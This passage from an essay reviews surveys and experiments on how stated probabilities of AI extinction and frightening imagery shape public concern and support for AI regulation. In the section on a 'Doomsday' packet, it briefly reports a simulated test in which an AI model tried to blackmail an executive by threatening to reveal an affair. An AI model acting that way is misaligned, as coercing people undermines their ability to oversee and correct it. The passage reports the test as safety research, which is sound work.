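Examples can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to guess the chance that a person in the United States would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check a guess about stings against death records, but no such records exist for extinction caused by AI.

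As of Karger's 2024 interview, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. In a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, predicted a smaller effect for both groups. Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. For instance, if the superforecasters' median fell by a factor of 1,000, it would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

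Even experts' probability estimates can depend on the form of the question. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), researchers asked some AI specialists how likely a development was by a certain year, and others by what year it would reach a certain probability. The two questions are logically equivalent, but for every prediction in the survey, the specialists' answers depended on which one they were asked.

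Asking people about an unlikely danger may raise their estimate of its probability. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) writes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to consider them. A survey that asks for the chance of extinction from AI may therefore produce a higher figure than most people ordinarily have in mind.

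### Answers of 1%, 15% and 50%

In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 responses, it estimated that the most common answer among US adults would be about 1%, the median 15% and the average 26%, and that about 13% would answer exactly zero.

A newspaper could truthfully report that Americans typically see a 1%, 15% or 26% chance. The 26% figure is the average, which is higher than the other two because some people gave very high answers.

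People's starting estimates differ so much that the same stated probability will alarm some readers and reassure others. Half of Americans would say 15% or more, so a 10% chance is better news than they expected. If someone who starts at 15% gives a newspaper's figure only a tenth of the weight, like the distrustful reader described earlier, a report of 10% will lower her estimate to 14.5%, and a report of 0.1% will lower it to about 13.5%. An experiment comparing the two reports would probably find no difference in how much she worries.

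People who give high figures don't always seem worried. In the same survey, 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all about negative effects of AI on their daily lives. Since half gave a chance of extinction of at least 15%, at least 18% of adults must have given a figure that high while worrying little or not at all. Some may not count a disaster decades away as part of daily life. Others may not have meant their figure literally, and Rethink Priorities warns that people who answer in percentages may not understand what the percentages imply.

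Karger gives a similar example. When a podcast interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause extinction, she described herself as an optimist and put it at about 15%. She evidently meant 15% to convey that the chance was low.

Pollsters rarely give people a reason to think hard about their answer. Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-term events. Those who could earn money for accurate forecasts did better than the rest.

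*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey that a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in 2018. It asked 395 Americans about human extinction from any cause. Some read that humans might "go extinct" and others that they might "be wiped out". The second phrase sounds more violent, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence about the effect of vivid language, since the phrases differ by only a few words and neither describes how humanity would end.

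Participants in that survey typed their own percentages. For the next 50 years, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed a number between them. One reader of the results suggested that 1% feels like the bottom of the scale, so a person who thinks the chance is one in a million may confidently type 1%. Participants' median confidence in their 50-year estimate was 80 out of 100, although 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about extinction.

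A survey's answer options can also limit what people say. When Randle and Eckersley surveyed people in four countries in 2013, their lowest option was 1 in 100, which they labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Respondents who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose a figure 10,000 times higher.

Identical questions can produce very different medians. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked several groups of Americans to choose the chance of extinction within 50 years from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. Two groups of more than 200 people answered the same question, and the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. Yet the averages across his studies ranged only from 11% to 18%. When about half the sample chooses something close to zero, a few more low answers can greatly reduce the median. The average depends mostly on the people who give high figures.

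High figures can mislead too, because people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin documented this habit in survey answers in the 1990s. If 80 people put the chance of extinction at 1% and 20 people answer 50% because they don't know, the average is 10.8%, which nobody believes. A pollster can reduce this problem by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they mean an even chance or are unsure.

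Careless answers also raise the average estimate of a rare event. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can easily answer much too high but not much too low, because the scale stops at zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* gives this "end-of-scale effect" as one reason people's estimates of rare events tend to be too high.

### When a number has nothing beside it

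People can understand a percentage and still not know whether it is large. Christopher Hsee, one of the two researchers behind the electric shock experiment, uses the word *evaluability* for how easily people can judge a quantity on its own. In one of his experiments, people said how much they would pay for second-hand dictionaries. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more for a copy with 10,000 entries and an intact cover than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw both offered more for the 20,000-entry copy. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know how many entries a dictionary should have.

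In a warning about AI, the stated probability is like the number of entries in a dictionary, and a killer robot is like a torn cover. Readers who see a single figure may not know what to make of it, but they will understand the robot at once. The robot could therefore determine how worried they feel even if it doesn't frighten them enough to make them ignore the figure. This explanation largely doesn't apply to the electric shock experiment, because people can tell that a 99% chance is nearly certain without comparing it to another figure.

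Researchers could make the figure easier to judge by showing each person both 0.1% and 10%, but respondents might then guess that they are supposed to worry more about the second. Researchers could instead compare the figure to a familiar risk, such as an American's roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. But the choice of comparison may affect the answer, since 1% looks small next to the chance of winning a coin toss and large next to the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, which is about 3,000 times lower. Every group in an experiment should therefore see the same comparison.

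Giving the odds in more than one format would also help, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends. The article advises against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. To contrast 0.1% with 10%, a researcher could write "1 in 1,000" and "100 in 1,000", so that readers only have to compare 1 with 100.

Some surveys explain percentages before asking for them. Respondents to the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) first read that 0% means an event will certainly never happen and that 50% means it is as likely as not. This should discourage people from using 50% to mean "I don't know". But the explanation puts everything below 50% into one category, "more likely not to occur", so it would not help people distinguish 0.1% from 10%.

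Even when a probability is clearly stated, other factors may affect how endangered people feel. In *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, Price and Matthews (2009) gave people descriptions of health threats that stated the probability of harm. Participants judged themselves less likely to be harmed when more people were exposed. An AI catastrophe would expose everyone on Earth, so readers may feel safer than the stated figure warrants.

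### Confusion that looks like neglect

Unreliable estimates can make people seem indifferent to probability. In the 2018 extinction survey, people who thought extinction likelier wanted the government to give it only slightly more priority (the correlations were 0.18 to 0.19). Random error in the answers could be hiding a stronger link, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second)

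Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that isn't random error. If the true correlation between probability estimates and priority ratings were 0.5, and their reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, the observed correlation would be about 0.19. Nobody has measured these reliabilities, but Greenberg's medians suggest the reliability of the probability estimates could be low.

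General confusion should weaken people's response to the stated odds in both abstract and vivid warnings. Comparing the two is misleading if the vivid warning makes people more likely to miss the figure. Suppose that everyone who notices the odds worries 20 points more at 10% than at 1%, and that everyone who misses them worries the same amount in both cases. If 90% of readers notice the figure in a one-sentence warning and 50% notice it in a page-long takeover story, average concern will be 18 points higher at 10% than at 1% for the warning, but only 10 points higher for the story. An analyst would calculate an interaction of −8 and might conclude that fear had made people neglect probability, when many of them had not noticed the number.

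Researchers can check whether people took in a stated probability by asking them to recall it. Some respondents will fail because they aren't paying attention. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports this problem in its survey of 300 people, where some answers contradicted each other. But excluding everyone who fails would bias the comparison, because readers who remember a number after a page about robots are probably more attentive, or better with numbers, than those who remember it after one sentence. It is better to keep everyone in the analysis, make the two texts the same length and put the figure where it is easy to see.

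Researchers who ask what probability people believe should do so after asking about concern, so that the question doesn't draw extra attention to the odds. The probability scale also needs plenty of room below 1%. Otherwise, people who accept a stated chance of 0.1% and people who accept one of 1% may both answer 1%, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the stated odds had no effect on belief.

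Asking people to compare risks may work better than asking them to type a probability. Morris describes a plan to name a known risk, such as being struck by lightning, and ask people whether another risk is higher or lower. An experiment on AI warnings could ask respondents whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than each of several familiar events. If people who read 10% ranked the catastrophe above more of those events than people who read 0.1% did, they must have taken in the figures and at least partly believed them.

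## Whether concern and support for regulation follow the stated probability

No published experiment seems to have told randomly assigned groups different probabilities of an AI catastrophe and then compared how worried they were or which laws they wanted. Standard survey methods, such as questions about willingness to pay or acceptable risk, would suit such an experiment.

Economists have calculated figures of this kind. Jones uses the official value of a life to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, but he didn't ask anyone whether they would pay that much.

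### Dividing a budget between disasters

The closest experiment varied the odds of unnamed disasters. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction, with a budget of $100 million. Participants learned how likely each of three independent disasters was and how far that chance would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their task was to divide the money to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

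This differs from an ordinary budget problem, in which the gains from each project add up. Humanity has to survive every one of the disasters, so the chances multiply. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that we have a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Suppose that we can either raise the 4% to 9% or raise the 40% to 80%. The second improvement looks eight times as large, but the first is better:

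9% × 40% = 3.6%

4% × 80% = 3.2%

Without any spending, the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% multiplies that chance by 2.25, while raising the 40% to 80% only doubles it.

The best use of the money therefore depends on the ratio s/a, where s is the current chance of surviving a disaster and a is how much the whole budget would add to that chance. A dollar achieves more where the ratio is lower. Spending on a disaster raises its ratio, so the best plan is to fund the disaster with the lowest ratio until it matches the next lowest, then split the rest between them. Suppose we have a 50% chance of surviving one disaster and a 60% chance of surviving another, and the whole budget would add 20 points to either. The ratios are 2.5 and 3. Spending half the budget on the first disaster raises its ratio to 3, and the other half is then shared equally, so the first gets $75 million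 in total and the second gets $25 million.

In the first experiment, 783 people each did six such tasks from a set of 120. They spread the money more evenly than they should have, and gave much more weight to what the money could achieve than to how likely each disaster was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model with one weight for the survival chance and another for the effect of spending. These weights were 3.63 and 2.98 for the best allocations, but 0.97 and 2.39 for the participants' allocations. So people responded to the odds in the right direction, but only about a quarter as strongly as they should have.

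A second experiment tested whether clearer wording would help. One group read the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of its happening. Another group also read the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance, which gave them most of the arithmetic. Neither group did better, and 59% of those who saw this factor failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

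Elga and colleagues report no difference in average allocations between the wordings (p = 1.00), but their test could not have found one. The three shares in a task always add up to the whole budget, so the average share is a third however people divide the money. The correlations between the wordings, from 0.83 to 0.90, are better evidence that people divided it in much the same way under each wording.

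In the experiment, people who had seen nothing frightening responded only weakly to stated odds. But they may have found the multiplication hard, which wouldn't affect someone rating their worry about one danger. They could also compare three sets of odds side by side, while someone reading a news report usually has only one. Nobody asked them how worried they were or whether they wanted new laws, and the money was imaginary.

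At the odds people quote for AI, how much more support a likelier disaster should get also depends on what action would achieve. Suppose that humanity faces one disaster with a 0.1% chance and another with a 10% chance, and that a programme could take 0.05 percentage points off either. Using it on the likelier disaster would be only 11% more valuable, because 99.9% and 90% are both high chances of survival. If the programme would instead halve either risk, using it on the likelier disaster would be 111 times more valuable. A statement that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction doesn't tell readers which case is closer to the truth, so similar support for action at both odds may reflect a guess about what the action would achieve.

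### Eleven arguments and one cited figure

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll about AI that showed some participants an expert probability. The group polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. One of the arguments was a control, which had the same heading as the others but only claimed that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

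The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points.

The change is small, and some of it may be noise. People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it gave them no reason to expect a catastrophe. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

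The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Buttons can instead hide real changes, since a person who moved from 6% to 24% would press the same one both times.

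The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It told people that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. The organisers found this result interesting because people who worry about AI often cite experts. A reader of the results suggested that people moved toward the number they had just seen. Half of the participants had started at 11% or higher, so 5% was lower than their own estimates.

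Even a small pull toward 5% would lower a group's average. If everyone moved a tenth of the way, an average of 24% would fall to 22.1%.

The same reader thought that people give pollsters higher figures than they believe, since the world would look very different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If so, the expert figure may have led people to correct a careless answer without changing their minds about the danger.

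If the suggestion is right, stated probabilities do affect what people say they believe. People may have learned something from the number, or it may have been an anchor, a figure that shifts estimates toward itself even when it carries no information. Telling one group that experts say 5% and another that they say 30% would show whether the number changes people's estimates. Comparing both with a group that sees an obviously arbitrary number would help separate learning from anchoring.

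The result could also be due to chance. The 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so about 45 read each one, and one argument had to rank last. If individual changes typically varied by 15 points, the standard error of each argument's average would be about 2.2 points, which is larger than the average effect across all the arguments. The organisers did no careful analysis and describe the poll as small and scrappy. They also didn't ask about worry or regulation, so the poll can show at most that people's estimates move.

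### An audience at Harvard

People's estimates moved further at the Harvard event in March 2026, where they heard an hour of discussion instead of reading one argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey, and their paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who responded both before and after the event.

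| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share putting the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The rise in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value. The median therefore can't rise from 50% by less than 20 points, the gap between the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 went up and 6 went down.

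This self-selected audience was also unusually worried before the talk, when 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would exaggerate the talk's effect.

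The answers on priority had little room to rise, and the increase from 93% to 96% represents about three people. Strong agreement had more room and rose by 12 points. The talk could have separately raised people's estimates of the danger and their support for action, so these results don't show that the first caused the second. There was no comparison group, and nobody gave different members of the audience different odds.

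The probability question also asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside intervention. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the actual chance of disaster is 10%, so the figure is a poor measure of how much danger people think we are in. It is a better guide to how much they think regulation could achieve, which is what ought to matter for their policy views.

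### Who wants regulation

Surveys that ask both how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it can at least show whether the two opinions are correlated. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) avoided the ambiguity of words like "concern" by asking 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from AI, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation.

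Both groups considered existential harms much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much worse if they happened. This suggests that ordinary voters can judge likelihood and severity separately when a survey allows it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the horror of extinction makes people overlook its probability. But the survey described the scenarios only in words, and rating how likely a harm is differs from deciding what to do about it.

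The voters rated the harms as both likelier and worse than the experts did, and they were also keener to slow AI down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that these findings are consistent. However, the two groups differ in many other ways. The experts had published at leading machine learning conferences, so a slowdown might harm their careers, and only 120 of the 8,000 invited agreed to take part. The gap between the groups was larger for impact (0.65) than for likelihood (0.31). If the voters' beliefs explain their policy views, the expected scale of the damage may matter more than its probability. Other researchers could test this by comparing individual voters, because the anonymised data are public.

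A much larger study did compare individuals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

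Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

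The experiment gives good evidence about which laws people prefer, because it randomly assigned the features they saw. The link with perceived risk is weaker evidence, because respondents already had their own opinions about risk. A person who already favours strict laws may describe AI as risky to justify that view. The proposals covered the workplace, policing and warfare, so a respondent might have been thinking of unfair dismissal rather than extinction. Including the chance of catastrophe as a fourth feature of each proposal would have directly tested how people respond to stated odds.

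Alternatively, people's support may depend more on the laws they think already exist than on the danger. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. In the model, 93.4% of people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 72.9% of those who thought the rules were too strict. Support also varied with voting intention.

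The gap of about 20 points is unsurprising, because someone who calls a law too weak has more or less said that they want legal requirements. It is more informative that nearly three-quarters of the people who thought the EU was going too far still wanted some law. This leaves little room for a stated probability to affect whether people think AI needs any legal rules. A question about how strict the rules should be would leave more room. The survey also asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable, but it measured their level of agreement, not the probability they assigned.

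Based on these studies, people who see more danger in AI probably want more regulation. None of the studies shows that their support depends on how probable they think the harm is, rather than on some other aspect of the danger, or that they would change their minds if an expert gave them a different probability.

### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an online panic followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

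If public opinion followed stated probabilities, we might expect it to have shifted that month. The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac described this as little changed from its 30 March poll.

The comparison is weak evidence that people ignored the warning, mainly because the question was about daily life. Someone could come to fear extinction in the 2030s and still find AI useful for homework and email. The question also couldn't detect stronger feelings among the 53% who already expected more harm than good, because it offered no more pessimistic option.

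A real effect could also be too small for polls to detect. If a quarter of adults came across Hubinger's figure and a tenth of them switched from "good" to "harm", the share answering "harm" would rise by 2.5 points, but two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points by chance. The 110 million views were of Coxon's post, not Hubinger's estimate, and one person can account for several views.

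The estimate was not new either. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". People who follow AI closely had little reason to revise their views in September, and others may have missed the number.

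Other polls suggest that concern was growing. After interviews on 18–21 September, YouGov reported that American concerns about AI were "rising quickly", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings. Neither trend can be attributed to Hubinger's figure, because worry could have been rising for months and the warnings included frightening statements as well as probabilities. Hubinger had also written that AI "could kill all humans", which might have alarmed people just as much without a percentage.

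Over a longer period, changes in concern have differed by political group. In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov found that by September 2026 concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Both groups could read the same scientists' estimates, so the estimates alone can't explain the difference.

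The Center for AI Safety's earlier one-sentence warning, published in 2023, contained no number. It was widely reported, but Trippenbach and colleagues see little strong evidence that it or similar warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. Comparing the two episodes can't isolate the effect of adding a probability, because AI had changed so much in between.

The public's own estimates make the September panic even harder to interpret. In principle, a scientist's estimate of "over 10%" should not have shocked a public whose median answer to Rethink Priorities was 15%, although Hubinger's figure covered only a decade. The panic suggests that many people had never taken their survey answers seriously, or that they were alarmed because the figure came from someone who builds these systems. Axios compared the estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next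 generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison makes the number easier to grasp, but it also adds a trusted insider and a picture of a plane crash, and either could frighten people whatever the odds.

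## Whether robot and superintelligence imagery raises concern or flattens it

The warnings of September 2026 mixed probabilities with frightening statements, but experimenters can separate the two by choosing what each person sees. So far they have varied only the descriptions, and most have found little or no change in average opinion. Because none of them varied the stated odds of catastrophe, they couldn't have detected whether the imagery flattens people's response to those odds.

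### Headlines about extinction

The largest of these tests used text without pictures. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group's headlines covered immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third's covered AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

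The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.25). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

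For their "capability" question, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it. The answers are therefore closer to a believed probability than to worry, although Hoes and Gilardi recognised that they might also reflect how bad people thought the outcome would be. Any extra worry may therefore come from a higher estimate of the danger rather than from probability neglect.

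The experiments also tested the fear, which Agar and Vilaça share, that stories about extinction draw worry away from other problems that deserve it. Even after reading about existential risk, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The second experiment suggested some displacement, as the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). But in the third and largest experiment the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change that could easily be chance. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points out of five, so worry about one danger from AI may spread to others. These results don't show whether AI stories displace worry about climate change, which was Agar and Vilaça's main example.

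In the third experiment, people rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. Few people can believe that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software, so the scale probably failed to capture how bad they thought each outcome would be, which matters for designing a better experiment. The voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues did rate existential harms as much worse.

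Opinions about policy may move less than beliefs about AI. In a May 2024 study of 3,165 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, including surveillance and harm to education. Compared with people who read only a definition of AI, they rated its likely effects on jobs, health care and other areas of life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale. Their support for federal regulation was only 0.21 points higher. The article gave reasons to worry about everyday harms, so the study didn't test takeover imagery or stated odds of catastrophe.

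### Human-like wording and a packet of warnings

Writers often describe AI systems as thinking, wanting or deciding. Such wording might make a system sound like an agent that could turn against people, as in a takeover story. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such wording, using text alone, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed the answers of 815 Americans with no background in computer science, each of whom had read seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read neutral articles about either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products, with or without human-like wording. In the human-like version, for instance, nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understood the mechanisms behind them.

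The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions, including whether humans might lose control of AI. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13. It was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers.

A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet taken from three published articles. These were an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper report about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to reveal an affair. The table compares this group's answers on a five-point scale with those of the four groups that read neutral articles.

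| Opinion | Doomsday group before | Doomsday group after | Change | Change in the neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first two changes were clear. The apparent drop in fear of losing control, in the last row, may be due to a change in the questions between the two surveys. The first survey used mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI, and the second used stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least in the Doomsday group, which had read the warnings, so the warnings may have raised fear of losing control compared with neutral articles. However, Hou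 and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group and found it inconclusive. The questions about safety testing also changed, but confidence rose in the other four groups, so its fall in the Doomsday group is probably real.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content matters more than its style. However, the packet doesn't isolate the effect of vividness, because it gave readers new information as well as frightening scenes. Learning that a model attempted blackmail in a test is a sound reason to think worse of AI safety.

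### Pictures of the Terminator

One experiment did use takeover imagery. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed pictures to a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). One group saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous AI from the Marvel films. A second group saw two friendly-looking real robots, a third saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, and a fourth saw no picture.

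Bingaman and colleagues also varied the text. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements and some read neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Their answers were combined into a score from 0 (least favourable to AI) to 4 (most favourable).

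The pictures had no significant effect on average (p = 0.25), while the sentences had a small effect. Support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.50 among those who read neither sentence, and 2.41 among those who read the warning. But the effect of a picture depended on the sentence beside it. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the speaker and Siri with the hopeful sentence.

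That gap of 0.48 points overstates the effect of the pictures. The two groups also read different sentences, and they had the highest and lowest averages of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Individual answers typically lay 0.9 points from the average, so the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone.

The experiment can't show whether the Terminator makes people ignore probability, because the warning contained no odds. It does offer a hint about whether frightening pictures stop people from taking in what they read. If they did, the sentences should have mattered less beside the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues think the opposite happened, and that a picture and a sentence with the same message reinforced each other. They suggest that people who knew little about AI couldn't tell what the pictures alone were supposed to mean. Even if people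 take in a sentence shown with a frightening picture, they may still ignore a stated probability.

The experiment also doesn't show whether film robots frighten people or make the danger seem silly, because Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for AI, not about fear or how seriously people took the subject. If the Terminator alarmed some viewers and amused others, average support might not change. The pictures did affect men and women differently, which is one sign that the average combines different reactions.

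Film robots may also be less common in the news than critics assume. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem suggests that robot pictures may confuse readers when the story has nothing to do with robots. But Boger and Lehmkuhl's *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* analysed 818 pictures that six German print publications ran with articles on AI, and found that people appeared more prominently than robots. If that is also true elsewhere, most readers of a news story about an expert's estimate will see a person beside it.

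### The words "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, call them "killer robots", and their opponents call the phrase a scare tactic. On the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter described a test of the phrase on 1,000 Americans. Half read questions in dry military language, and half read questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". The answers hardly differed. But with 500 people in each half, percentages can differ by about six points by chance, so the test could have missed a small effect.

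Carpenter and Kevin Young later ran another survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They varied the label and also asked people which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the respondents answered this before the questions on weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the whole sample.

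Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of it. They assigned only the reminder at random, so the difference between fans and other people may have some other cause. Surveys have also found that regular viewers of science fiction are more favourable to AI than other people, so the films evidently don't make all their fans more fearful.

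The effect on fans contrasts with the Harvard event, where newcomers changed their minds most. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. Reminding people of films may affect only those who have seen many of them, while arguments work best on people who haven't heard them before.

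Information about the weapons' purpose had more effect than the label. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Like the Doomsday packet, his experiment changed what people knew or believed about the technology, not just the words for it.

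In an older survey, published in 2019, researchers asked 2,000 Americans whether careful management was needed for AI, for robots, or for both, with each person asked about only one of the three. About 84% agreed for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both, and the differences could have been chance. The respondents did not treat the words as synonyms, since 68% of those asked which technologies used robotics picked industrial robots, compared with 40% of those asked which used AI. But because agreement was above 80% for every wording, a more frightening word had little room to raise it.

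All four of these experiments varied words, not pictures. The film questions came closest to imagery, but they only asked people to remember films.

### Whether fear changes the weight people give to risk

A study of factory robots, *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), comes nearer to measuring flattening because it compared how strongly people's views depended on risk after they read different articles. In the study, 1,150 people in Germany each read a short newspaper article about robots that work alongside humans. The article was positive or negative and dealt with safety, jobs or workers' independence. Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of such robots.

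People who saw more risk thought the robots were less valuable. This link was stronger after a negative article (a coefficient of −0.69) than after a positive one (−0.52). If bad news had dulled people's response to risk, the link should have been weaker after the negative article, so the result is some evidence against flattening.

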